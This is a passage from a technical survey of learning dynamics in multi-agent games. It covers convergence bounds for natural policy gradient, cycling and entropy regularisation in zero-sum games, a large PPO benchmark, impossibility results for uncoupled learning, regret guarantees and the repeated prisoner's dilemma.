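Fox, Zhang, Sun, Alatur, Cen and their colleagues all assume that each player knows the exact average payoff of every action against the others' current policies. With sampled payoffs, the potential no longer rises at every update. In the earlier example of two players who cooperate 99% of the time, most sampled updates move towards cooperation, which lowers the potential. Fox and colleagues' argument requires the potential to rise at every update, not just on average. Alatur and colleagues add that it isn't clear that $c$ stays above zero with sampled payoffs.

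The theorems also assume tabular policies, with a separate logit for every action in every state. Players whose neural networks share weights across states don't follow the natural gradient of the potential exactly.

Even without a neural network, the bounds become enormous on a modest grid. For games with states, Sun and colleagues prove

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \text{Nash gap}(\pi^k) \le \frac{2M\phi_{\max}}{K(1-\gamma)}\left(1 + \frac{2\sqrt{n}\,\phi_{\max}}{c\,\delta\,(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

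In this formula, $M$ is one divided by the smallest share of discounted time that any joint policy spends in any state, so it is at least the number of states. Two players on separate squares of a 10 by 10 board have 9,900 joint positions. If such a game had a potential, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound would guarantee an average Nash gap of 1 only after about 11 billion exact updates. A player's total discounted reward in this game is at most 100.

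## Zero-sum games: cycling, and convergence with an entropy bonus

Matching pennies has no potential function, so the convergence proofs for potential games don't apply to it. Two natural-gradient players with a fixed learning rate spiral away from its equilibrium. An entropy bonus can make them spiral inwards instead, though in most games they then settle near a Nash equilibrium rather than exactly at one. The size of the bonus also mattered a great deal when researchers trained PPO on much larger zero-sum games.

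### A lap of matching pennies

Let $p$ be the row player's probability of heads and $q$ the column player's. Heads pays the row player $4q-2$ more than tails, and it pays the column player $2-4p$ more. Each natural-gradient update adds $\eta$ times these amounts to the players' logit gaps between heads and tails. A learning rate of 0.5, larger than in earlier examples, makes the pattern visible within a few updates:

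| Update | Row plays heads | Column plays heads | $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.354 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.155 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.467 | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 0.499 | 0.015 |
| 13 | 0.558 | 0.971 | 0.007 |
| 18 | 0.987 | 0.558 | 0.003 |

The column player first moves towards tails to avoid a match, and the row player follows. After about 18 updates the players have completed a cycle, but the row player now plays heads 99% of the time instead of 80%.

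The last column of the table shows the effect of the finite steps. Under the replicator equation, the continuous-time version of the rule, the logarithm of $p(1-p)$ changes at the rate $-2(2p-1)(2q-1)$ and the logarithm of $q(1-q)$ changes at the opposite rate. The product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ therefore stays at 0.04, and the players follow a closed orbit through their starting point.

If we plot the two logit gaps against each other, this orbit curves around the equilibrium. A finite update moves the players in a straight line along the tangent, so they always finish outside the orbit. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) describes the same effect as an energy that stays constant in continuous time and never falls in discrete time.

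A smaller learning rate $\eta$ slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. A lap takes 63 updates and increases the distance by 37% when $\eta = 0.1$, compared with 628 updates and 3% when $\eta = 0.01$.

### Growing areas and sampled actions

Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, study whole sets of starting points at once, measuring their volume in the space of accumulated payoffs. In matching pennies, we can do this with a small patch of starting points in the plane of the two logit gaps. One update multiplies the patch's area by the determinant of the update's derivative matrix,

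$$1 + 16\eta^2\, p(1-p)\, q(1-q).$$

This is always above 1. In the example, the first update enlarges a small patch by 16%. In continuous time, the area doesn't change.

In any region where both players keep the probability of each action above some minimum, every patch grows by at least a fixed factor per update. The region has a finite area, so no patch can stay inside it forever. Cheung and Piliouras proved a general version of this for multiplicative weights in zero-sum games, under mild conditions. They also proved that, arbitrarily close to any starting point, there is another from which both players eventually put nearly all their probability on one action each. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where no such pair of policies is an equilibrium, the players then move away from these policies and repeat the process indefinitely. An action whose probability has fallen to $\delta$ takes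 on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\eta$ updates to recover, so the players can stay near one action each for a long time.

The growth also makes learning chaotic, because tiny differences between starting policies become large. If both players win when the coins match, the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus sign, and areas shrink. A variant called optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the previous ones, instead contracts volume in zero-sum games and expands it in games where the players' payoffs are identical, so stability in one class of games doesn't carry over to the other.

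These results assume that players respond to each other's exact probabilities. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies players who sample their actions instead. After each round, a player learns what each of its own actions would have earned against the action its opponent drew. In matching pennies with a learning rate of 0.1, every round then moves the gap between each player's two logits up or down by 0.2. Two players who start at the equilibrium would stay there under exact updates, but sampling moves them off it in the first round.

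Bailey and colleagues proved that, when the equilibrium mixes all the actions, the share of rounds in which the players' policies lie in any fixed region away from the boundary goes to zero. They also proved that two players using multiplicative weights play nearly deterministic policies almost all the time. Sampling noise therefore doesn't stop the policies from spiraling outward. The players in this setting still see the payoffs of actions they didn't take, which an independent learner normally doesn't.

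### Why the average can still converge

A player's logit gap is a running total of payoff differences. If $x_T$ is the row player's gap after $T$ updates, adding up the updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t<T} q_t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{x_T - x_0}{4\eta T}.$$

The column player's average policy approaches even odds as long as the row player's gap grows more slowly than the number of updates. In the example, the row player's gap rises from 1.39 to 4.32 over 18 updates. Over those updates, the average probability of heads is 0.58 for the column player and 0.49 for the row player, although both players' current policies have swung from one extreme to the other.

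Bailey and Piliouras worked out how fast the distance grows under gradient descent, which turns accumulated payoffs into probabilities by projection instead of a softmax. In two-action zero-sum games with a mixed equilibrium, each lap adds a roughly constant amount to the distance and takes time proportional to the distance. The distance therefore grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and the average policy converges exactly to the equilibrium with any fixed learning rate. For multiplicative weights with a fixed rate, the general guarantee is only that the average policy gets within an error proportional to $\eta$.

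### The entropy bonus as friction

An entropy bonus of temperature $\tau$ pulls both players back towards even odds by shrinking their logit gaps by a fraction $\eta\tau$ at every update, while the payoffs keep pushing them around the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, one update now multiplies the distance by

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by 27% per lap instead of growing by 37%. The players spiral inwards only if $\eta < 2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$, so a weak bonus requires a small learning rate. At this temperature the limit is about 0.2. At the learning rate of 0.5 used in the table, the players would still move away from the equilibrium.

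The entropy bonus does not shift the equilibrium in matching pennies, because both players already choose heads half the time. Suppose instead that a match on heads pays the row player 3 rather than 1, and the column player loses the same amount. At the Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads a third of the time. At temperature 1, the quantal response equilibrium has the row player choosing heads 47% of the time and the column player 31%, with a Nash gap of 0.25. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 changes the probabilities to 35% and 32% and reduces the gap to 0.02.

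In games with several states, cycling can become chaotic even without finite steps. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied matching pennies with two states. The first player wins on a match in one state and on a mismatch in the other, and the game switches state whenever the first player chooses heads. Their players learn by an actor-critic method. The critic estimates the value of each action, and the policy update is multiplicative weights in every state with an entropy bonus. With accurate values, this is the entropy-regularised natural-gradient rule. The critic learns much faster than the policies change, so Geng and colleagues could describe learning by a differential equation:

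$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D(z) - \tau z.$$

Here $z$ is the list of logit gaps and $D(z)$ is the list of corresponding differences in long-run value. The second term damps the motion and makes the influence of past payoff differences fade over a time of about $1/\tau$.

Geng and colleagues proved that, without the bonus, learning preserves a weighted form of volume, so it cannot converge from all nearby starting points to an equilibrium that mixes every action. When the players cared only about immediate rewards, their policies followed closed cycles in each state. At a discount factor of 0.5 the paths became more complicated, and at 0.95 they were chaotic. Starting policies that differed by 0.001 in each probability led to visibly different paths.

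With an entropy weight of $\tau = 0.1$, small deviations from the equilibrium died out at every discount factor tested. At a discount factor of 0.95, all ten randomly chosen starting policies converged to even odds in both states. In general, small deviations die out if $\tau$ exceeds the fastest rate at which value feedback amplifies them near the equilibrium. This result concerns almost continuous learning, so it doesn't establish which larger steps would still converge. In the simulations without a bonus, the policy's learning rate was $10^{-7}$, a hundred-thousandth of the critic's.

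### Guarantees for zero-sum Markov games

*Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) proves that the current policies converge with finite step sizes when optimism is added to the entropy-regularised natural gradient. At each iteration, each player first takes a provisional step to predict its next policy. Both players then make their actual updates using payoffs against the predicted policies, which counteracts the outward drift.

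Their work builds on an earlier result for matrix games, where the error shrinks by a fraction $\eta\tau$ per update. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and temperatures up to 1, that result allows a learning rate of 0.25. In matching pennies with a temperature of 0.01, the ordinary rule needs a learning rate below about 0.02. Cen and colleagues note that Sokota and colleagues later proved the same kind of convergence without optimism, but with a stricter limit on the learning rate.

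In a Markov game, the payoff of an action includes future rewards, which depend on policies that are still changing. The players therefore update their estimates of each state's value slowly, moving them by a fraction $\eta\tau$ at a time. Cen and colleagues proved that the duality gap of the regularised game is at most a constant times

$$\left(1 - \frac{(1-\gamma)\eta\tau}{4}\right)^t, \qquad \text{provided that} \quad \eta \le \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{32000\,|\mathcal{S}|},$$

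where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. This is called linear convergence, because the bound falls by the same fraction at every update. The fraction can be minute. For two players on a 10 by 10 board, with 9,900 joint positions and a discount factor of 0.99, the permitted learning rate is about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. At temperature 0.1, halving the bound would take about $9 \times 10^{17}$ updates.

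The limit covers the worst case, and Cen and colleagues say it could be looser in some games. For games that end after $H$ steps, they also proved a much more usable result, in which the permitted learning rate is $1/(8H)$ regardless of the number of states. A 100-step game therefore allows a rate of 0.00125.

These theorems guarantee convergence to the quantal response equilibrium. Returning to the original game can add up to

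$$\frac{\tau\left(\log|\mathcal{A}| + \log|\mathcal{B}|\right)}{1-\gamma}$$

to the duality gap, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{B}|$ are the numbers of actions of the two players. As in potential games, a smaller target gap $\epsilon$ therefore needs a lower temperature and more updates. Their number grows as $|\mathcal{S}|/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. The players also need exact values for their actions and have to tell each other the entropy of their policies.

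*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extends this approach to three or more players on a network. Each player's reward is a sum of payoffs from pairwise games with its neighbours, and the players' rewards add up to zero. The rule is again optimistic multiplicative weights with an entropy bonus. For $N$ players and $H$ steps, the permitted learning rate is $1/(16N^2H)$, and the number of updates needed grows as $N^2H^3/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The players must know the game's rules and see one another's policies, so they aren't independent learners. The result covers only games of fixed length, because finding a stationary equilibrium in the infinite-horizon version is computationally hard in general.

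Ma tested the rule on ten random games with three players, five steps, two states and two actions. Lower temperatures led to smaller final Nash gaps but needed more updates, as the theorem predicts. The runs used 200,000 updates at temperature 0.1 and 20 million at 0.001.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves that a different rule converges when players see only the current state and their own actions and rewards. As with the sampled natural gradient, the rule's payoff estimates can produce huge updates after rare actions. Zhang limits these updates with a logarithmic penalty on small probabilities, similar to the one used in potential games, and a minimum probability for every action. The players revise their value estimates only once they have visited every state since the last revision. The regularisation decreases as those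 estimates improve, so the policies approach a Nash equilibrium.

With high probability, the duality gap of the current policies falls as $t^{-1/4}$ over $t$ steps of play, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the gap takes about 16 times as many steps. The best earlier rate under the same conditions was slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$, at which halving the gap takes more than 500 times as many steps. Zhang assumes that the players reach every state from every other in a bounded expected time, whatever policies they follow. Grid worlds where players can stand still violate this assumption, because two players who never move visit only one state.

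### Magnetic mirror descent and PPO

Sokota and colleagues' rule, magnetic mirror descent, brings these ideas closer to PPO. At each update, the player chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)}{\eta} - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$. The first penalty keeps the policy close to the current policy $\pi_t$, and the second pulls it towards a fixed reference policy $m$, the magnet. If the magnet gives every action the same probability, setting the derivatives equal as before gives

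$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \pi_t(a)^{1/(1+\tau\eta)}\, e^{\eta Q(a)/(1+\tau\eta)}.$$

This is exactly the entropy-regularised natural-gradient update with temperature $\tau$ and learning rate $\eta/(1+\tau\eta)$. In a matrix game, the two methods therefore differ only in how they parameterise the learning rate.

PPO with an entropy bonus also raises expected reward, rewards randomness and limits the size of each update, though it limits updates by clipping. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argued from this similarity that PPO should work well in zero-sum games too. They suspected that earlier studies, most of which had used PPO only as a weak baseline, had tuned it badly, in particular by giving it too small an entropy bonus.

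### Seven thousand training runs

To test this, they chose five two-player games with hidden information that were large enough to challenge a neural network but small enough that they could measure the result exactly. In Liar's Dice, each player rolls two five-sided dice in secret. The other four are classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 by 3 Hex in which players can't see their opponent's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the classical versions and loses the turn in the abrupt ones. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, meaning distinct histories of what a player has seen and done, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, a common test game.

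The measure was exploitability, which is half the duality gap. It is the average amount a best-responding opponent would win when playing each side half the time. It is 0 at a Nash equilibrium, and in these games a score of 1 means losing to that opponent every time. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes it exactly in about 30 to 90 seconds.

They compared PPO, a variant called phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent with four methods designed for such games. Fictitious play trains a best reply to the average of all past policies. Double oracle trains a best reply to an equilibrium mixture of past policies. Counterfactual regret minimisation reduces regret separately at every information state. R-NaD penalises distance from a reference policy and periodically replaces that reference with the current policy.

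Rudolph and colleagues tested 35 combinations of game and method. For each combination, they tried 50 random settings with three seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran each combination's best five settings again with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the project took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

| Approach | Method tested | Exploitability results |
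|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | PPO, phasic policy gradient, magnetic mirror descent | Best overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| Changing reference policy | R-NaD | Close or equal in a few cases, usually worse |
| Fictitious play | NFSP | Close or equal in a few cases, usually worse |
| Double oracle | PSRO | Mostly poor, with occasional success in classical Dark Hex |
| Regret minimisation | ESCHER | Uncompetitive in all five games |

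Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking. For PSRO, the median exploitability over 50 settings was at least 0.98 in all four board games. Even at the best tenth of its settings, it was 0.79 in classical phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.75 in abrupt Dark Hex. In a separate check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues used magnetic mirror descent and obtained approximate exploitabilities of 0.14 and 0.20 in those two games. These figures may understate the true exploitability, and the policies are still far from equilibrium. A form of regret minimisation that stores a policy for every information state and uses exact payoffs reached 0.0004 and 0.001.

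The entropy coefficient had a large effect. On average, the policy-gradient methods did best with values between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. An experimenter who used those defaults could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work in such games. The implementation normalised advantages, so these coefficients aren't temperatures in the game's payoff units.

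Rudolph and colleagues implemented magnetic mirror descent by adding a divergence penalty to their PPO code, so its near tie with PPO is less informative than it looks. It is more surprising that both did better than R-NaD. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) points out that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, whereas magnetic mirror descent has guarantees only for a quantal response equilibrium. After 10 million steps with a neural network, that theoretical advantage evidently mattered less than other sources of error.

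The comparison has some limits. Four of the five games are closely related, and Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Tuning also favored the policy-gradient methods, because their search began at an entropy coefficient of 0.05, taken from Sokota and colleagues' work, while most other settings began at library defaults. Each policy-gradient method trained one network for both players, so the experiments don't cover separate networks. Preliminary runs suggested that all the methods would keep improving beyond 10 million steps, so longer training could change the ranking.

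## Other general-sum games: what can and cannot be guaranteed

Most games are neither potential games nor zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs can be related in any way, and no simple learning rule based on a player's own payoffs reaches a Nash equilibrium in all such games. However, some equilibria attract policies that start nearby, and when players have low regret, their play averaged over time comes close to a looser kind of equilibrium.

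### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's update doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. It may depend on the player's own payoff table and on everyone's current policies. They proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth, continuous-time rules that use no history beyond the current policies, and convergence here means that small deviations from the equilibrium decay exponentially.

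One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 by mismatching player 2, player 2 by mismatching player 3, and player 3 by mismatching player 1. At the only equilibrium, everyone plays heads half the time.

Suppose an uncoupled rule converged in this game and in all similar ones. If player 3's reward for playing heads against tails rises from 1 to 1.02, player 1 must play heads with probability 0.505 to keep player 3 indifferent. In the new equilibrium, player 1 does so and the other two still play even odds, so the rule must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so the rule must also leave player 1 at rest at 0.505 in the original game when the others play even odds. The rule therefore doesn't correct a small deviation by player 1 alone, and the same argument applies to the other two players. This means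 the diagonal entries in the matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium are all zero. Stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal.

Independent natural policy gradient is uncoupled because a player's advantages depend only on its own payoffs and the others' policies. In this game, with a learning rate of 0.1, almost any small deviation from the equilibrium eventually doubles about every 27 updates. Smaller steps don't help because the paths spiral outwards even in continuous time, whereas in matching pennies the continuous-time paths are closed orbits.

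An entropy bonus with a temperature above 0.25 makes the three players converge to even odds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because in the game with the 1.02 payoff they would settle at a quantal response equilibrium instead of the Nash equilibrium.

Independent PPO uses even less information, since each player sees only its own rewards and samples of the others' behaviour. However, its steps are finite and random, and its critic and optimiser retain information from earlier rounds, so the theorem applies directly only to an idealised version. A baseline that averages several players' rewards, as in GRPO, makes the rule coupled.

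### Ways around the theorem

Uncoupled rules can still converge in special families of games, including potential games and two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing which family a game belongs to gives a player information about the others' payoffs. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player's own payoffs determine its opponent's.

Memory and deliberate randomness can also help players reach an equilibrium. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in any game that has one. However, their procedure works by searching for an equilibrium, and PPO's sampling noise and momentum don't amount to such a search.

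Players can also share information about their payoffs. In *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games*, Song, Wang and Zhang (2019) let each player use the other's payoff gradient to predict the other's next policy, then respond to that prediction. They proved that this method converges to a Nash equilibrium in all two-player, two-action games. In matching pennies, their conditions allow any learning rate below 0.25.

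One bit of communication per player per round can be enough for players to settle on the better equilibrium. In Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin's *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), players try out deterministic policies at random and broadcast whether they are content. A player can report being content only if its policy is close enough to a best reply, and it does so more often when its payoff is higher. With one setting of this rule in the stag hunt, both players always report being content after hunting stag together, but only a quarter of the time after hunting hare together. They then commit to the joint policy for which everyone reported being content most often, which here is hunting stag.

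### Strict equilibria attract, mixed ones do not

An equilibrium is strict if every player has exactly one best reply. Strict equilibria are always pure. The prisoner's dilemma has one, the stag hunt has two, and matching pennies has none.

Near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action has an expected payoff at least $m > 0$ higher than any alternative's. Each natural-gradient update therefore increases that action's logit relative to every other action's by at least $\eta m$. This makes the action more likely and keeps all the players near the equilibrium, which preserves the margin for the next update. With exact payoffs, policies that start near the equilibrium converge to it at any learning rate.

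*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves a converse for a family of continuous-time rules that includes multiplicative weights. In almost all games, an equilibrium that isn't strict can't be both stable and attracting. The speed at which a player's logits change depends on the other players' policies but not on the player's own, apart from a constant that the softmax ignores, so a small region of starting points keeps its volume in logit space as the players learn. An attracting mixed equilibrium would have to shrink the region to a point, which would reduce its volume to zero. A strict equilibrium lies at infinite logits, so a region can move towards it without losing volume, even as the corresponding policies become almost identical.

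In the stag hunt, near the mixed equilibrium at 75%, the hunters' deviations grow at a rate of 0.75 per unit of time if both deviate in the same direction, and shrink at the same rate if they deviate in opposite directions. The hunters reach this equilibrium only if they start exactly on the line between the two basins of attraction.

The overall conclusion is the same when payoffs are sampled. For a class of low-regret rules with noisy feedback, an equilibrium is stable and attracting with arbitrarily high probability exactly when it is strict. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a survey of learning in markets where algorithms set prices and place bids, credits this result to Giannou and colleagues (2021).

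The attraction may be only local, even if a game has just one strict equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues prove this by adding a third action to matching pennies. In one version of their game, both players earn 1 if both choose the third action. If only one does, that player loses 2 and the other loses 1. The only strict equilibrium is for both to choose the third action. But if both players start with equal probabilities, it earns −1 on average and the other two earn −1/3, so natural-gradient players start to choose it less often. Once both choose it less than a third of the time, it earns less than heads or tails however they mix those two, so its probability keeps falling and they are left playing matching pennies.

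### What low regret guarantees

A player with low regret earns nearly as much as the best single action in hindsight would have earned against the same play by the others. If every player's average regret goes to zero, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one action. Formally, a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions is such an equilibrium if

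$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\left[r_i(a)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\left[r_i(b, a_{-i})\right]$$

for every player $i$ and every fixed action $b$. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) states the link precisely: after $T$ rounds, average joint play satisfies this condition up to an error equal to the largest regret divided by $T$.

Natural policy gradient with exact payoffs has low regret in a matrix game because it is multiplicative weights. For payoffs between 0 and $h$ and $k$ actions, Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a bound on average regret of

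$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}},$$

provided that the learning rate is tuned to $T$. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 6,900 rounds, with a learning rate of about 0.002 in this report's units. At a fixed learning rate, the bound levels off above zero. The guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to PPO, which starts each batch with an ordinary gradient step, because the ordinary softmax gradient can have high regret, as it did in the three-action test by Hennes and colleagues.

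Low regret has a strong implication in the prisoner's dilemma. Each time a player cooperates, defecting would have paid at least 1 more, so the share of rounds in which it cooperates can't exceed its average regret. Players with an average regret of 0.1 cooperate at most 10% of the time. (This calculation leaves out any retaliation, since regret treats the other player's actions as fixed.)

In the stag hunt, low regret implies much less. Suppose the hunters both hunt stag in half the rounds and both hunt hare in the other half. Each earns 3.5 on average. A hunter who switched to always hunting hare would earn 3, and one who switched to always hunting stag would earn 2, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In general, low regret guarantees each hunter about 3 per round, but it doesn't determine how often they hunt stag.

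With more actions, the condition can allow very poor play. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a player scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −3 for a tie, and can pay a fee of 0.1 that has no effect on the result. Paying the fee is always a mistake. If both players always pay it, and their throws are equally likely to be any of the six combinations that don't tie, each averages −0.1. A player who committed to rock without the fee would win, lose and tie a third of the time each, for an average of −1. The same is true of paper and scissors, so neither player would gain by committing to one action, and this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

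A player using multiplicative weights would not keep paying the fee, because each update shifts probability from every fee-paying action to its free version. The regret guarantee alone does not prove this. A stricter measure, swap regret, compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. Hartline explains that players with low swap regret reach correlated equilibria, and the fee example is not one. He also describes a construction that turns any low-regret rule into one with low swap regret.

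### Stable points that are not equilibria

In a game where players choose real numbers, gradient learning can settle where someone would gain by deviating. In Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry's *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018), a family of two-player games has this property. One member has the rewards

$$u_1 = -x_1^2 - 3x_1x_2, \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 + x_1x_2.$$

If each player follows its own gradient in small steps, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both converge to 0 from any starting point. Yet with $x_1 = 0$, player 2 earns $x_2^2/2$, so $x_2 = 0$ is its worst choice, and moving to $x_2 = 10$ would earn 50. Player 2 stays at 0 because when a small step raises $x_2$ above 0, player 1 lowers $x_1$ until player 2's gradient becomes negative and pushes $x_2$ back down.

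Policy gradient can also avoid some Nash equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that, with small enough learning rates, players who start at random have zero probability of converging to an equilibrium that is a strict saddle point of the learning dynamics. They looked for such equilibria in games where two players control a shared system with linear policies and quadratic costs. They drew 1,000 random systems for each setting, and in up to about a quarter of them, the Nash equilibrium they computed was such a saddle point.

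False stable points of this kind can't occur in a matrix game with one adjustable probability per action. A player's expected payoff is then linear in its own probabilities, so if any deviation would raise its payoff, a small step towards that deviation would too. Song and colleagues use this to prove that a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no player's gradient points in a direction that player can move.

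The softmax adds fixed points that are not Nash equilibria, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Natural-gradient players who start with every action at positive probability can't converge to these points, so if their policies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. The argument is the same as for potential games, because it doesn't require a potential. It also applies state by state in a Markov game with exact values and a separate logit for every action in every state.

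The argument fails when a neural network shares weights across states, because the player can no longer adjust each probability separately. It also fails with an entropy bonus, which moves the rest points away from Nash equilibria.

### Two conditions for convergence

Bichler and colleagues use a condition called variational stability. In a matrix game, take each player's payoff from its current policy and subtract what its equilibrium policy would earn against the others' current policies. The equilibrium is variationally stable if these differences add up to a negative number at every other joint policy nearby, and globally so if this holds everywhere. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of cooperating, hunting stag or playing heads:

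| Equilibrium | Sum of the differences | Where it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | $-p - q - 2pq$ | Everywhere else |
| Both hunt hare | $8pq - 3p - 3q$ | Near hare |
| Both hunt stag | $-(1-p)(4q-3) - (1-q)(4p-3)$ | Near stag |
| Matching pennies at even odds | $0$ | Nowhere |

Bichler and colleagues prove that, in the first case, projected gradient ascent converges from every starting point if the learning rate is small enough. This method adds the gradient directly to the probabilities and then moves the result back to the nearest valid policy.

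For natural-gradient players taking very small steps, the sum in the table is the rate of change of the total Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium policies to the current ones. When the sum is negative, the players get closer to the equilibrium by this measure. In matching pennies the divergence stays constant, so the players orbit.

A negative sum at the starting point doesn't guarantee convergence, because the players may leave the region where it is negative. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$ in the stag hunt, the sum for hare is −0.18, but natural-gradient players with equal learning rates of 0.1 end up hunting stag. But if the divergence starts low enough, the players can't leave the region. In the stag hunt, this guarantees convergence to hare whenever $(1-p)(1-q) > 1/16$, which is true of about 76% of starting pairs.

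Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, propose a condition on gradients instead. Their $n$-sided PL condition requires, for some constant $\mu_i > 0$ and every joint choice of parameters,

$$\left|\nabla_i u_i\right|^2 \ge 2\mu_i \times (\text{the most player } i \text{ could gain by deviating alone}).$$

Under this condition, if all the gradients are zero, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so every resting point is a Nash equilibrium. This rules out the false stable point in the quadratic game. Games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs satisfy the condition when the policies are bounded and the starting states vary in every direction.

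The prisoner's dilemma with softmax policies doesn't satisfy the condition. When both players cooperate half the time, the squared gradient is 0.375 times the possible gain. At 99% cooperation it is only 0.0004 times the gain, and the ratio goes to zero as cooperation approaches certainty, so no positive $\mu_i$ satisfies the condition. The condition also assumes that a best reply exists at finite parameters, but the best reply here is to defect with probability 1, which needs infinite logits. The stag hunt violates the condition even at moderate probabilities, because the squared gradient shrinks faster than the possible gain near the 75% threshold. Natural-gradient players still converge to defection from any softmax start in the prisoner's dilemma, so the condition isn't necessary for convergence.

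Even where the condition holds, simultaneous gradient learning may not converge. Chao and Etesami's basic method updates one randomly chosen player at a time, and it failed to converge in a test game whose equilibrium was a saddle. Their modified method converged in that game, but it uses the gradients of the other players' objectives, so it isn't uncoupled.

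## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: why simple learners usually defect

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so learners that reach an equilibrium must defect. When the game repeats, mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium if players can remember the last round and care enough about later ones. Independent learners still usually defect, because at the start of training neither player's behaviour depends on what the other does.

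### What memory adds

A memory-one policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the opening round and then copies the co-player's last move. Always defecting is also a memory-one policy. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, because cooperating with someone who defects regardless lowers a player's payoff by 1 per round and doesn't change what the other player does.

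Whether two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the other player's last one, so a player facing it needs to compare just three patterns of play:

| Reply to tit-for-tat | Rewards by round | Total at $\gamma = 0.4$ | Total at $\gamma = 0.6$ | Total at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 5.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
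| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5.7 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 6.0 | 7.8 | 26.3 |

Cooperating is at least as good as steady defection if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and at least as good as alternating if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge \frac{5}{1-\gamma^2}, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

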